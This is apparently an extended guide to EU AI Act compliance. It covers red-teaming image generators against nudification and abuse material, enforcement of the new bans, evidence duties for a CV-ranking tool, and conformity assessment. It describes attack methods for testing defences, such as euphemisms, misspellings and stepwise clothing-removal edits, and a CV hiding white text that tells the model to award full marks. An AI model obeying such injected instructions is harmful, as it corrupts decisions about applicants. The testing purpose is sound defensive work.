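The company first needs to find out whether users can repeatedly obtain prohibited images without technical skill. A useful test includes direct requests, euphemisms, misspellings and other languages, as well as a series of innocent-looking edits that each remove a little more clothing. Testers should repeat every request because image generators give different results each time. They can use photographs of adults who have consented to the test, or artificial faces. Artificial faces are easier to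 obtain, but testers cannot use them to check whether a filter designed to recognise real people works.

If the testers make 3,000 attempts and the safeguards stop all of them, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.1%. This is the upper limit at 95% confidence, which a common statistical rule estimates as three divided by the number of attempts. If users made a million similar attempts in a year, as many as 1,000 could succeed. The calculation assumes that users behave like the testers, but in practice users share the methods that work.

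A low failure rate is less reassuring when users can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one image. The company should therefore measure how often a determined user succeeds, and report results for each method of attack separately. An average over all requests could hide one phrasing that works every time, which is the kind of reproducible outcome the Act describes.

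For each version of the product, the company would record the requests it tested, the number of attempts, the failures and the resulting changes. It would also count the lawful requests that the system refused, such as those for swimwear or medical illustrations. Article 5 does not require that count, but without it the company cannot tell whether a stricter filter is reasonable for its product.

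The safeguards must also correct misuse, so besides testing before release, the company needs a channel for victims' reports and a way to detect repeated attempts. When someone finds a way round the filter, the company should block it, add the method to its test set and rerun the whole set, since a fix can weaken another safeguard.

No harmonised standard covers the Article 5 prohibitions. The standards being prepared support the requirements for high-risk systems, so a provider cannot gain a presumption that its safeguards satisfy Article 5. No standard states how low a failure rate must be, either. A rate of one in 10,000 might look adequate for a small design tool but alarming for a service with hundreds of millions of users. The Commission published draft guidelines on the two bans the day the bans took effect, with comments open until 8 January 2027, so providers had to judge their own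 safeguards before final guidance existed.

The test is harder still to apply if the company releases its model for download. The company can then no longer watch for misuse or repair the copies, and under recital 12, corrective measures depend on how a provider distributes its system. Users can often remove a filter or install a small add-on that restores the blocked ability. The Act does not define when such a change is a "significant technical modification". If a ten-minute installation counts as one, responsibility shifts towards whoever offers the altered version to others; otherwise, the original company may be responsible for what the altered copy produces.

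### Testing for illegal material

A company can test its safeguards against intimate deepfakes without making illegal images by using consenting adults or artificial faces, which fall outside point (ba). It has no such option for child sexual abuse material, because even fully synthetic images can be illegal. A tester who gets past the safeguards may therefore commit a crime by generating the images that show the safeguards failed.

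Point (bb) makes an exception where a "without right" defence applies under national law. The term comes from Directive 2011/93/EU, which requires member states to punish conduct involving such material when it is "without right". Under recital 13, the exception includes the legitimate use of a system in red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make it fail) and evaluation, if the aim is to assess compliance with the ban.

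That helps with the AI Act but does not fully protect the tester. The directive allows but does not require member states to provide defences for purposes such as medicine and science, and a recital cannot create a defence in national criminal law. According to Recital 15, the new bans also do not prevent prosecution under other laws. A company with testers in several countries would need legal advice in each of them before trying to generate anything.

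Some tests avoid the problem. The company can send harmful requests to the filter with image generation switched off and count how many get through. It can check separately whether the model produces adult nudity and whether it produces realistic children, since a model that can do both may be able to combine them. It can also search its training data for known abuse images with the help of organisations that hold digital fingerprints of them. This evidence is indirect, so the company may know less about its safeguards against the most serious material than about its other safeguards.

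### Enforcement of the new bans

The first official step targeted companies that may help people find nudification apps, which make a clothed person in a photograph appear naked. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, on 2 December 2026 the Commission formally requested information from Meta, Apple (about its App Store) and Google (about its search engine and Google Play). These requests, which are not findings that anyone broke the law, used the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, to ask how the companies prevent the spread of such apps.

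National authorities and the AI Office are responsible for enforcing the AI Act's own bans, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The Commission has opened a complaint tool for systems within the AI Office's remit, and victims can also go to court.

On the same day, Mantzarlis and Benjamin Shultz reported in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) that nine of the biggest nudification sites were still accessible from at least two EU countries. They had uploaded an AI-generated picture of a woman to each of the ten most popular sites. Eight removed clothing and six undressed her completely without payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026), a summary of a WIRED report. The only protection the researchers found was a box for users to tick confirming that they had the necessary consent.

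The test produced no prohibited material because the woman in the picture did not exist, but it showed that the sites will undress a woman in a picture on request, with no evident way to protect real people. The tick box almost certainly falls short of recital 12, because it records the user's claim, not the consent of the person in the photograph.

The ten sites had more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, including over six million from the EU, according to *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026). The only site that appeared to have closed was governed by Estonian law. A check on the first day cannot show whether enforcement will work, but regulators had known the date since July. Austria's Green party complained that the government had not yet named a competent authority (Grüne, 2026). That matters because a national authority will usually be responsible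 for a small site that runs someone else's model. The AI Office has exclusive powers over a system built on a general-purpose model only if the model and the system come from the same company or group (European Parliament and Council, recital 31).

Some services that contribute to the harm may lie outside Article 5. For the October policy brief *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members, 46 of them women, to deepfake pornography. That total includes old search results and forum requests; they found live manipulated images of eight members, all women. Another 22 members appeared on "gateway" sites, which place a link to a nudification tool beside a person's portrait or biography. These sites may neither supply nor use an AI system, but the brief argues that the ban should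 cover them.

### Does a ban need a prior check?

There is a good case for leaving prohibited practices without an assessment procedure. Assessment helps when a product can be made safe enough to sell, but the legislators decided that most of these practices should not happen at all. A duty to show that a system involves no prohibited practice would fall on every AI provider, including the makers of spam filters, and the worst offenders would ignore it. The operators of nudification sites, for example, would probably not have filed an honest account of their products. More paperwork would add little in such cases, where a regulator needs the power to find and stop the service.

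The argument is weaker for borderline products from ordinary companies. A firm that sells "engagement analytics" to call centres may believe that its software detects tiredness, which is not an emotion under the Act, when it in fact detects frustration. Its customers cannot easily tell the difference, their employees may not know that the software exists, and the firm has no duty to record its reasoning. An authority will probably learn of the product only through a complaint or a leak.

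The high-risk rules will expose some of these cases. Most emotion recognition and biometric categorisation that falls outside the bans is high-risk, so from December 2027 providers will need technical files that an authority can inspect. The only uses on the high-risk list that are close to banned manipulation are systems meant to influence votes. A shopping assistant that pressures lonely customers into ruinous purchases could therefore break Article 5 without ever falling into a category that requires documentation, and the best evidence of the harm would be in the provider's sales data.

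Requiring a short internal record, like the one for exemptions from the high-risk list, would narrow this gap. The burden would be small if the law required it only from providers whose systems meet most of the conditions of a prohibition. Inspectors could compare the record with the product, though it would not stop a dishonest company.

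## What must the provider of a high-risk system be able to show?

Article 8 requires high-risk systems to comply with Articles 9 to 15, taking into account their intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. These articles set out what a provider must examine, measure and document, but they contain hardly any figures and mostly let the provider decide which results are good enough. The provider records those decisions in a technical file, which it examines itself or, for some systems, submits to a notified body.

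*From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) breaks these articles into individual requirements and classifies them. Articles 9, 11 and 12 mostly call for processes and documents. The requirements specific to AI are concentrated in Articles 10, 13, 14 and 15, though they make up only two of the 16 requirements in Article 13. A company that already certifies products will find much of the work familiar, but it will also need people who can measure how a model behaves.

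The company whose CV tool shows recruiters the five best matches might buy access to another firm's large language model and use it to score each CV against the job description.

### Articles 9 to 15 in turn

Article 9 requires a risk management system that runs throughout the product's life. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and evaluate them, including under foreseeable misuse. It must then reduce those risks through design as far as technically feasible, control those it cannot eliminate, and inform or train deployers. The natural way to show this is with a register that links each risk to a measure against it and a test of that measure. One entry for the CV tool might be that the model marks down career breaks, which would disadvantage people returning from parental leave.

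The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", but Article 9 does not specify who judges or by what standard, so in practice the provider makes that judgement. The article covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. An employer's prejudices may therefore fall outside it.

Under Article 10, training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Article 10 does not define "sufficiently representative". The provider should be able to show where the data came from, who labelled it, what it is supposed to measure, which biases it might contain and what was done about them. Under Article 42, a system trained and tested on data reflecting the setting where customers will use it is presumed to meet the requirement to take that setting into account.

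If a provider develops a high-risk system without training a model, Article 10 applies only to its test data. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, apply this reading to recruitment tools that use a bought-in language model unchanged. The reading is practical because the provider cannot inspect the model's training data. But the model may still have learned bias when someone else trained it, and the provider's tests have to detect that bias.

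Article 11 requires the technical file, whose contents Annex IV lists.

Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring once the system is in use. The article lists specific items to record, such as the start and end of each use, only for remote biometric identification. The maker of a CV tool has to decide what to log. Useful entries would include the model version, the job description, each applicant's score and whether the recruiter departed from the ranking.

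Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, but the provider must keep the technical file for ten years. If an applicant complains after eight months, the logs may already have been deleted. The file would still explain how the tool scores people in general, but nobody could reconstruct that applicant's score.

Article 13 requires instructions for use that tell deployers the system's purpose, its level of accuracy and how the provider measured it, the circumstances that could create risks, and the measures for human oversight. The instructions need to give results for particular groups of people only "when appropriate". Such results seem appropriate for any recruitment tool, but a reluctant provider could cite the phrase to argue for leaving them out.

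Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. For remote biometric identification, two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

A screenshot of an override button proves that recruiters can reject a ranking, but not that they notice when they should. The company could test this by planting known errors in a set of rankings and counting how many the recruiters correct. Article 14 does not mention such a test or set a pass rate. In its 2024 brief *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, the Commission's Joint Research Centre expected the standards to set criteria for testing whether oversight works, with human participants where necessary.

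Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. For accuracy, the provider needs test results and a reason for choosing its metrics. To test robustness, it could submit the same CV several times and in several file formats, and check whether the rank changes. Systems that keep learning after release also need protection against feedback loops, in which biased outputs become inputs for later decisions.

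Cybersecurity includes protection against attacks specific to AI, such as tampering with training data or feeding the model inputs designed to mislead it. An applicant might hide white text in a CV telling the language model to award full marks, so the company should test the system with this trick. The JRC brief warned that even the standards might not be able to prescribe accuracy metrics and thresholds for every system.

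### The quality management system

Articles 9 to 15 mostly concern the product, but Article 17 requires the provider to have written policies and procedures for thirteen aspects of its own work, including design control, testing and its frequency, data management, changes to the system, incident reporting, contact with authorities and the responsibilities of managers and staff. Where harmonised standards do not cover a requirement, the provider must also set out how it will meet it by other means.

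For the CV tool, one procedure might require staff to repeat the bias tests before switching to a new version of the language model. The company should also have release records showing that staff followed the procedure.

Banks and other financial institutions that comply with the internal governance rules of EU financial services law automatically meet most of Article 17, but they must still meet its requirements on risk management, monitoring after release and incident reporting.

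### The technical file

The provider must finish the file before placing the system on the market and keep it up to date. Annex IV lists nine items the file must contain, "as applicable" to the system.

| Annex IV item | What the CV tool's file might contain |
|---|---|
| 1. General description | Purpose, version, supported languages, screenshots, instructions for recruiters |
| 2. Development process | The language model it uses, the prompts, the origin of the test CVs, security measures, signed test reports |
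| 3. Functioning, limits and control | Error rates for different groups of applicants, foreseeable harms, oversight measures |
| 4. Suitability of the metrics | Why the company counts qualified applicants whom the tool rejects |
| 5. Risk management | The risk register and the reasons for accepting the remaining risks |
| 6. Changes over time | Each switch to a newer language model |
| 7. Standards applied | Harmonised standards or, without them, a detailed description of the company's own solutions |
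| 8. Declaration of conformity | A copy |
| 9. Monitoring after release | The plan for checking performance at customers' sites |

Item 3 explicitly includes accuracy for specific groups and, unlike Article 13, omits the qualifier "when appropriate". A provider that leaves these figures out of its instructions will usually still need them in the file, where an authority can find them.

The same test can provide evidence for several articles. A comparison of error rates between men and women is evidence about data (Article 10), risk (Article 9) and accuracy (Article 15). *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) recommends a structured map that links evidence to the obligations in Annex IV and Article 17, which would help an assessor find a result without reading the whole file.

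Punzi and colleagues show how much work these short provisions require. With staff from the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, they turned Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into a toolkit for recruitment systems with 94 checklist items and 488 questions. One question asks which features of a candidate the developer assumes will predict job performance. Suggested evidence includes the prompts and the results of ablation tests, in which the developer removes one detail from a CV, such as the name of a university, and measures how the score changes. The toolkit has not yet been tested with users, so nobody knows how long it takes to complete or whether it improves the resulting file.

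### Testing before release

Article 9 requires the provider to test the system to find out which measures against risk work best, and to make sure that the system performs consistently and meets the requirements. The provider can test at any stage of development but must do so before the system goes on the market or into service.

The tests must use "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to the system's intended purpose. A metric is the quantity measured, such as the share of qualified applicants whom the tool rejects. A threshold is the limit that quantity must meet, and "probabilistic" suggests that the provider should allow for chance in the result.

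The provider does not have to file its thresholds with anyone before the test. Annex IV requires dated and signed test reports but does not expressly require a date for the thresholds, so an authority may be unable to tell whether they were set before the test. A separate test plan, signed and stored in a system that records every change, is therefore much better evidence than a threshold that first appears in the final report.

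Article 3 distinguishes validation data, which developers use to tune a system, from testing data, which they use for an independent evaluation. If the company adjusts its prompts after every failed test and then repeats the test on the same CVs, those CVs have in practice become validation data, and the company needs new CVs for a convincing final result.

### A CV-ranking tool in numbers

Suppose the company collects 500 past applications from people who were qualified for the job, 400 from men and 100 from women. The tool wrongly rejects 48 of the men (12%) and 18 of the women (18%), a gap of 6 percentage points.

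With so few women, chance could account for much of the gap. The standard error of the difference is the square root of (0.12 × 0.88 / 400) + (0.18 × 0.82 / 100), or about 4.2 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 8 points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly minus 2 to plus 14. Because the interval includes both zero and a gap of 14 points, the test proves neither that the tool disadvantages women nor that it is fair. For every 10,000 qualified women who apply, a gap of 6 points means 600 additional wrongful rejections, and a gap of 14 points means 1,400.

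The company could record the test like this:

| Entry | Text in the file |
|---|---|
| Test | Version 2.3, tested on 15 March 2027 under a plan signed on 1 March |
| Data | 500 qualified applicants for office jobs, 400 men and 100 women; two recruiters judged their qualifications without seeing names |
| Metric | Share of qualified applicants whom the tool rejects |
| Thresholds in the plan | No more than 15% for either sex, and a gap of no more than 5 points |
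| Result | Men 12%, women 18%; gap 6 points, 95% interval from minus 2 to plus 14 |
| Decision | Both thresholds missed; no release |
| Next step | Find out whether career breaks lower the score, correct the tool and repeat the test on new CVs with more women |

Doubling the number of men to 800 would reduce the margin only from 8.2 to 7.9 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the small group of women. With about 220 women and the same error rates, the interval would just exclude zero. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size, the company would need about 550 qualified applicants of each sex.

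The Act does not set an acceptable gap or a sample size. If the company had chosen 20% and 10 points as its limits, the same tool would have passed. It would also have passed under a rule that the difference must not be statistically significant, but that rule is easier to pass with a small sample, since almost no gap is significant in a test with twenty women. A stricter rule would require the upper end of the interval to stay below the limit, which would give the company a reason to collect more data.

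The company can also choose how to present the result. It could report that qualified women are 50% more likely than qualified men to be wrongly rejected (18% against 12%), or that they are 93% as likely to get through (82% against 88%). Both statements are correct. A careful provider reports the underlying counts so that readers can calculate either figure.

The test result also depends on who decided that the 500 applicants were qualified. If the company relied on its customers' past hiring decisions, and those customers underrated women, many qualified women would be missing from the test and the tool would look fairer than it is. Future standards on bias may narrow these choices. EU equality law applies in any case, so a tool that passes its provider's own test could still discriminate unlawfully.

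### Using sensitive data to find bias

The company can compare men and women under ordinary data protection law, because sex is not one of the "special categories" of personal data that the law protects more strictly, such as ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. To find out whether the tool disadvantages disabled applicants, the company would have to process data that it is normally forbidden to use.

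Article 4a, which the Omnibus created to replace Article 10(5), makes an exception where such processing is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. All the following conditions apply:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- The provider limits reuse of the data and protects it with state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).
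- Only authorised people have access, and the provider documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its data protection records explain why the processing was necessary and why other data would not have been enough.

The first condition is hard to meet for a CV tool. The company could write artificial CVs that differ only in one detail, such as membership of a disability association, and compare their scores. It may use real health data only if it can explain why this test would miss something important, for instance because disabled applicants' careers differ in ways the artificial CVs do not reproduce.

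Two of the safeguards also make the results harder to check later. If no other party may access the data, a company that wants an outside auditor to repeat the analysis will need legal advice first. Once the company deletes the data, nobody can rerun the test, so the file has to describe the method and results in enough detail for others to assess them without the data.

The exception now also covers deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of other AI systems and models, although Article 4a does not oblige them to look for bias. According to recital 9 of the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council also wanted providers to be able to use the exception to prepare before the high-risk requirements apply. Some guides, including Punzi and colleagues' toolkit, still cite Article 10(5), which no longer exists.

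### Testing on real applicants

A tool that works well on old CVs may do worse when recruiters use it under time pressure. Testing in real conditions under Article 60 is optional, and the main safeguards are these:

- The provider submits a testing plan to the market surveillance authority, which must approve it. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved unless national law rules out tacit approval.
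- The provider registers the test, with police and border systems again in the non-public section of the EU database.
- The test may last up to six months, and the provider can extend it by another six if it notifies the authority and explains why.
- Participants give informed consent, can withdraw at any time without disadvantage and can demand the deletion of their data. Police may dispense with consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, provided the test does not harm the people concerned.
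- Qualified people oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse and disregard the system's output.

Authorities can inspect a test without warning. The provider must report serious incidents and is liable for damage under the ordinary liability rules.

Consent is difficult in recruitment because applicants may fear that refusing will lose them the job, even if the consent form says otherwise. Those who agree may also differ from those who refuse, which would bias the result. Reversibility is just as difficult, because an employer cannot give a rejected applicant a post that someone else has filled. The safest design is probably for recruiters to assess every application without seeing the tool's ranking, and for the company to compare the two afterwards. That measures the tool's accuracy without affecting anyone's chances, but it doesn't show how recruiters behave when they can see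 the ranking.

The Omnibus extended Article 60 from Annex III systems to products in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices. For Section B products, such as machinery, the new Article 60a lets member states set up their own frameworks with similar safeguards.

### Information from suppliers

The company's evidence depends partly on the supplier of its language model. Under Article 25(4), the two must agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the supplier will provide so that the company can comply fully with the Act. The rule also covers suppliers of tools, services and components. It exempts free and open-source components offered to the public, unless they are general-purpose AI models.

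The Act does not specify what the agreement must contain. Punzi and colleagues point out that large model suppliers have far more knowledge and bargaining power than their customers, and can invoke trade secrets. The provider is still responsible for the conformity assessment. The AI Office may recommend voluntary contract terms, but had not published any when Punzi and colleagues wrote in November 2026.

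A supplier's refusal does not excuse a gap in the technical file. The company can make up for some missing information by testing the model from the outside, but those tests cannot show how the supplier plans to change it. If the supplier replaces the model, the error rates in the file may no longer be accurate. A useful contract would therefore fix the model version, require notice of changes and give the company time to repeat its tests. With a downloadable model, the company can keep the version it tested and examine its workings more closely, so Punzi and colleagues list additional evidence for open models, such as an analysis of which features influence the score.

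A customer that turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one becomes its provider. Article 25(2), as amended, then requires the original provider to supply sufficient technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing where these are relevant. This duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. An employer that ranks applicants with a general chatbot against the vendor's terms may therefore have no right under Article 25(2) to the information it needs as a provider.

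### Simpler rules for smaller firms and secure products

The Omnibus made several of these duties lighter, mostly by changing how companies present their evidence.

| Relief | Who can use it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified technical documentation (Article 11) | Small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs, under 250 staff) and small mid-caps (under 750 staff) | All the elements of Annex IV, on a Commission form that notified bodies must accept |
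| Simplified quality management (Article 63) | SMEs | Articles 9 to 15, monitoring and incident reporting |
| Proportionate quality management (Article 17) | All providers, with particular regard to SMEs and small mid-caps | The rigour needed to make the system comply |
| Cybersecurity through the Cyber Resilience Act (Article 42(3)) | Makers of products covered by that act | Accuracy and robustness |

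(The staff limits are simplified, because turnover and assets also count.)

None of the reliefs for smaller firms lowers the standard that the system must meet. A start-up with ten employees may describe its bias test more briefly than a multinational, but it needs just as many CVs to detect a gap of the same size. Testing may therefore take more of a small company's budget than the paperwork that the Omnibus simplified.

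The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, sets security requirements for products with digital elements. If a high-risk system and its maker's processes meet those requirements, the system counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15. Recital 19 of the Omnibus limits this to the requirements that the maker's declaration under the Cyber Resilience Act covers. The company should therefore check whether its declaration covers attacks such as hidden instructions in a CV. A tool that runs purely as an online service may fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act.

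The Commission can also limit particular duties under Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 for makers of products in Section A of Annex I, where their sector's law already offers equal or better protection. It must specify these cases by 2 August 2027.

### Trials on real systems and documents

Until the requirements apply, the evidence about how they work comes from small studies.

*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) describes an attempt to certify a system that recognises emotions in faces, using an assessment catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. The catalogue relies mainly on documentation. The system's documented accuracy looked acceptable, but technical tests showed high entropy and low confidence, meaning the model tended to spread its probability over several emotions instead of settling on one. The researchers added measures of both, and tested fairness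 between demographic groups and performance on altered images. One system is not enough to establish how common the problem is, but the cause is general, because an accuracy score counts a lucky guess the same as a confident correct answer. A provider could therefore meet the duty to declare its system's accuracy and still miss this kind of unreliability.

Well-written documentation may also become less informative as language models improve. *AIReg-Bench* (2025), which tests whether language models can assess compliance with the Act, used technical documentation written by a model. Researchers gave the model an extract from the Act, a short description of a system and a compliance profile, and told it to produce a coherent and realistic set of facts. A company could use the same method to describe tests that nobody ran. Anyone examining a file should therefore ask for the dated logs and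 raw results behind it, and repeat a few tests where possible.

*Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues, 2026) applies software called TERE4AI to the public documentation of two real open-source systems, one that ranks résumés and one that outlines organs in medical scans. TERE4AI searches a system's documentation for 44 facts that help determine its risk level, then uses a language model to write requirements for that system. It found no value for 38 of the facts about the résumé system and 39 about the medical one. These files were not meant as technical documentation under the Act, and TERE4AI did not read the code, so the developers may well know more than they published. But the result shows that a buyer could not judge either system's risk category from its public documents with much confidence. Five experts in AI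 ethics agreed that the résumé system was high-risk but split over the medical one: three called it high-risk, one thought it was prohibited and one could not tell.

The software did better at turning the law into tasks. It produced 250 requirements for the two systems, and the experts rated a random sample of 37 drawn from Articles 9 to 15. A majority considered nearly all of them correct, complete, clear and specific to the system. The experts compared each requirement with the wording of the Act and did not check whether either system met it. Software like this could help a small company list its tasks, but the company would still have to do the testing.

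Simpler tools offer less help with that list. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) examined tools that help companies work out their duties under the Act and found that they cover less once the questions move beyond classification. Only four checkers covered logs, and only four covered accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A company using a checker that omits accuracy could learn that its CV tool is high-risk but not that it must measure how often the tool is wrong.

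## When can a provider assess its own system, and when must an outside body do it?

Article 43 of the Act determines who judges whether the evidence in the completed technical file is good enough. For nearly all the uses listed in Annex III, the provider judges this itself. An outside body takes part only for some biometric systems and for products whose own safety law requires one.

A provider can find its procedure by going through these questions in order and stopping at the first yes:

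1. Is the system high-risk because of a product law in Section B of Annex I, such as those on aircraft and machinery? Article 43 does not apply, and the manufacturer follows the sector's own procedure.
2. Does a product law in Section A, such as the one on medical devices, cover the system? The provider follows the procedure in that law, with the AI requirements added.
3. Is it a biometric system under point 1 of Annex III? The provider may assess it alone if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise it needs a notified body.
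4. Does the system have a use listed in points 2 to 8 of Annex III, such as recruitment or credit scoring? The provider assesses it alone.

The Omnibus rewrote Article 43(3), which governs the second question, so it matters which version a guide describes. The European Commission's *Article 43* page still shows the old paragraph, with a warning that it is out of date. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025) and *Conformity assessment of high‑risk AI systems under the EU AI Act* (2026), an overview by the German engineering association VDE, both predate the change.

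### Which listed uses need an outside body?

Article 43(2) requires providers of systems under points 2 to 8 to use internal control, so a maker of recruitment software cannot get a certificate under the Act even if it wants one. The Omnibus added a list of codes in Annex XIV that defines which systems a notified body may assess, and the list covers only Section A products and biometric systems. The software maker can still hire a private auditor, but the audit does not replace its own assessment.

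Under Article 43(6), the Commission may extend all or part of the notified-body procedure to points 2 to 8 without new legislation. It must first consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether there are enough notified bodies to do the work.

Point 1 covers remote biometric identification, emotion recognition and systems that sort people by sensitive characteristics. It does not cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as face unlock on a phone. Providers of point 1 systems need a notified body if there are no harmonised standards or common specifications, or if they have only partly applied the available ones. If the Commission cites a standard with a restriction, the notified body examines only the restricted part.

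With most of the standards still missing, a biometric provider would need a notified body today. This may change once the standards are complete. A company that follows all of them will then be able to assess its own face-identification system, but one that uses its own method, even a better one, will still need an outside body. The notified body is therefore a substitute for standards, not the result of a decision by legislators that biometric systems are always too risky for self-assessment.

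When a biometric system for the police or for immigration or asylum authorities needs an outside assessment, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. Under Article 74(8), that authority is the data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions of independence. For systems used by the EU's own institutions, it is the European Data Protection Supervisor. This keeps sensitive police systems away from private assessors, but the authority that approves a system must also supervise it afterwards and may be slow to find fault with its own decision.

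The special rule does not cover all police software. A tool that evaluates the reliability of evidence falls under point 6 of Annex III, and one that helps examine visa applications falls under point 7. Providers assess these tools without an outside body unless the tools are biometric.

### Internal control, step by step

Under Annex VI, the provider makes three checks:

1. It verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17.
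2. It examines the technical file to assess whether the system meets the requirements in Articles 8 to 15.
3. It verifies that the design and development process, and the monitoring planned for after release, match what the file describes.

AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, developed its *Conformity assessment guideline* (2025) during a pilot with companies. The guideline sets out tasks for these checks. The provider goes through the thirteen parts of Article 17 one at a time. It then checks that the file covers each requirement and chooses a way to assess compliance, such as reading documents or testing the system again. Qualified staff who know the system carry out the third check.

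For the CV tool, the third check might reveal that the file describes version 2.3 with one language model, while the release log shows that developers switched to another model a week after the bias test. Every document could have been accurate when it was written, but the test results would no longer describe the product on sale. The company would have to repeat the tests before declaring conformity.

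Annex VI does not require new tests, a written report or an assessor from outside the development team, but AESIA expects the provider to document the whole procedure and keep the record available for the market surveillance authority. This is good advice, because without that record the company could produce a file and a declaration but could not show that anyone had compared them. A sensible minimum would be a short report, written by someone who did not build the tool, that lists the evidence for each article, any gaps and how the company closed them.

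The guide also states that the assessment counts as passed once the provider has carried out the three checks. That is too generous if read literally, because a provider that finds a failure has to correct it first.

### Assessment by a notified body, step by step

The procedure on the European Commission's *Annex VII* page combines an audit of the company with an examination of the system. The provider chooses a notified body and declares that it has not made the same application to another, so it cannot pay several bodies and use the first favourable answer. Article 45 also requires notified bodies to inform each other of refusals, which makes it harder for a refused provider to try elsewhere.

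For an audit of its quality management system, the provider submits its procedures, a list of the AI systems they cover and the technical file for each. The notified body decides whether the procedures satisfy Article 17 and gives its reasons. If the provider later wants to change the procedures or add a system to the list, it must tell the notified body, which decides whether a new audit is necessary.

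**Examination of the file and data.** The provider applies separately for the assessment of each system. Where relevant, and only as far as its task requires, the notified body gets full access to the training, validation and test data, remotely if appropriate.

This access may conflict with Article 4a, under which nobody else may access sensitive data that a provider processes to detect bias. To check whether a face-identification system makes more errors for one ethnic group, an assessor needs to know which group each face belongs to. The Act does not specify how the two rules apply together. Until the Commission or a court clarifies this, the notified body may have to build its own test set or rely on figures it cannot fully reproduce.

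The notified body can ask for more evidence or further tests. If it is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself. These tests can take a lot of work. To confirm with 95% confidence a claimed rate of no more than one false match in 10,000 searches, an assessor would need to run about 30,000 searches without a false match. Notified bodies will therefore probably repeat selected tests and rely on the provider's data for the rest.

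Under Annex VII, the notified body may examine the model itself, including its parameters, only after it has tried all other reasonable means and found them insufficient. It must give reasons for its request, and trade secret and intellectual property law still applies. Tests that don't look inside the model are usually enough to measure error rates, but they are less suited to finding a hidden weakness that appears only with an unusual input. To find one, the assessor may need access to the model much earlier than Annex VII allows.

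If the system conforms, the notified body issues a certificate, which can contain conditions. Otherwise, the body refuses and gives detailed reasons. If the problem lies in the training data, the provider must retrain the system before applying again.

**Surveillance.** The notified body continues to audit the provider periodically, can visit the premises where staff develop and test the system, and may retest certified systems. Annex VII sets no interval for these audits. For medical devices, AESIA says surveillance includes annual audits, unannounced visits and recertification every five years.

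Smaller companies pay lower fees, in proportion to their size, and the notified body must keep their administrative burden down.

### Products with their own safety law

EU product laws mostly use a common set of procedures called modules, lettered A to H. Under module A, the manufacturer checks everything itself. Under module B, a notified body examines the design or a sample, and a second module then ensures that the manufactured products match it. Module G covers the inspection of individual units, and module H relies on an approved quality system. The laws on medical devices have their own equivalents.

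Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, mapped the procedures for all the laws then in Section A. The four authors work for Germany's accreditation body, DAkkS, which checks the competence of the organisations that perform such assessments. The article carries a disclaimer that its views are not necessarily those of DAkkS. Their tables show how much the answer depends on the product:

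| Product | Can the manufacturer assess it alone? | Main route with a notified body |
|---|---|---|
| Toys | Yes, if it applies harmonised standards | Examination of a sample (B), then the manufacturer's production control (C) |
| Lifts | No | Several combinations, including full quality assurance with a design examination (H1) |
| Gas appliances made in series | No | Examination of a sample (B), then checks on products or production |
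| Protective equipment in the highest risk category | No | Examination of a sample (B), then checks on products (C2) or production (D) |
| Medical devices in classes IIa, IIb and III, unless custom-made | No | Audit of the quality system and review of the documentation, or alternatives |

Article 43(3) keeps these procedures and adds the AI Act's requirements to them. The original text also gave notified bodies the powers in Annex VII to inspect data, order or run tests and, as a last resort, examine the model. The Omnibus kept those powers and added the audit and continuing surveillance of the quality management system. Although the European Parliament and Council call part of this a "technical correction", a gas boiler manufacturer whose sector's procedure never included an audit of its quality system may now need one for the AI in its boilers. If the manufacturer already has a quality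 system, it can include the AI procedures there.

#### Avoiding a third party by using standards

Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its product alone if it applies harmonised standards. For a product with high-risk AI, Article 43(3) allows this only if all of the following are true:

- The product law offers the option.
- The manufacturer has applied harmonised standards to meet all the relevant product requirements.
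- It has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover every AI requirement in Articles 8 to 15.

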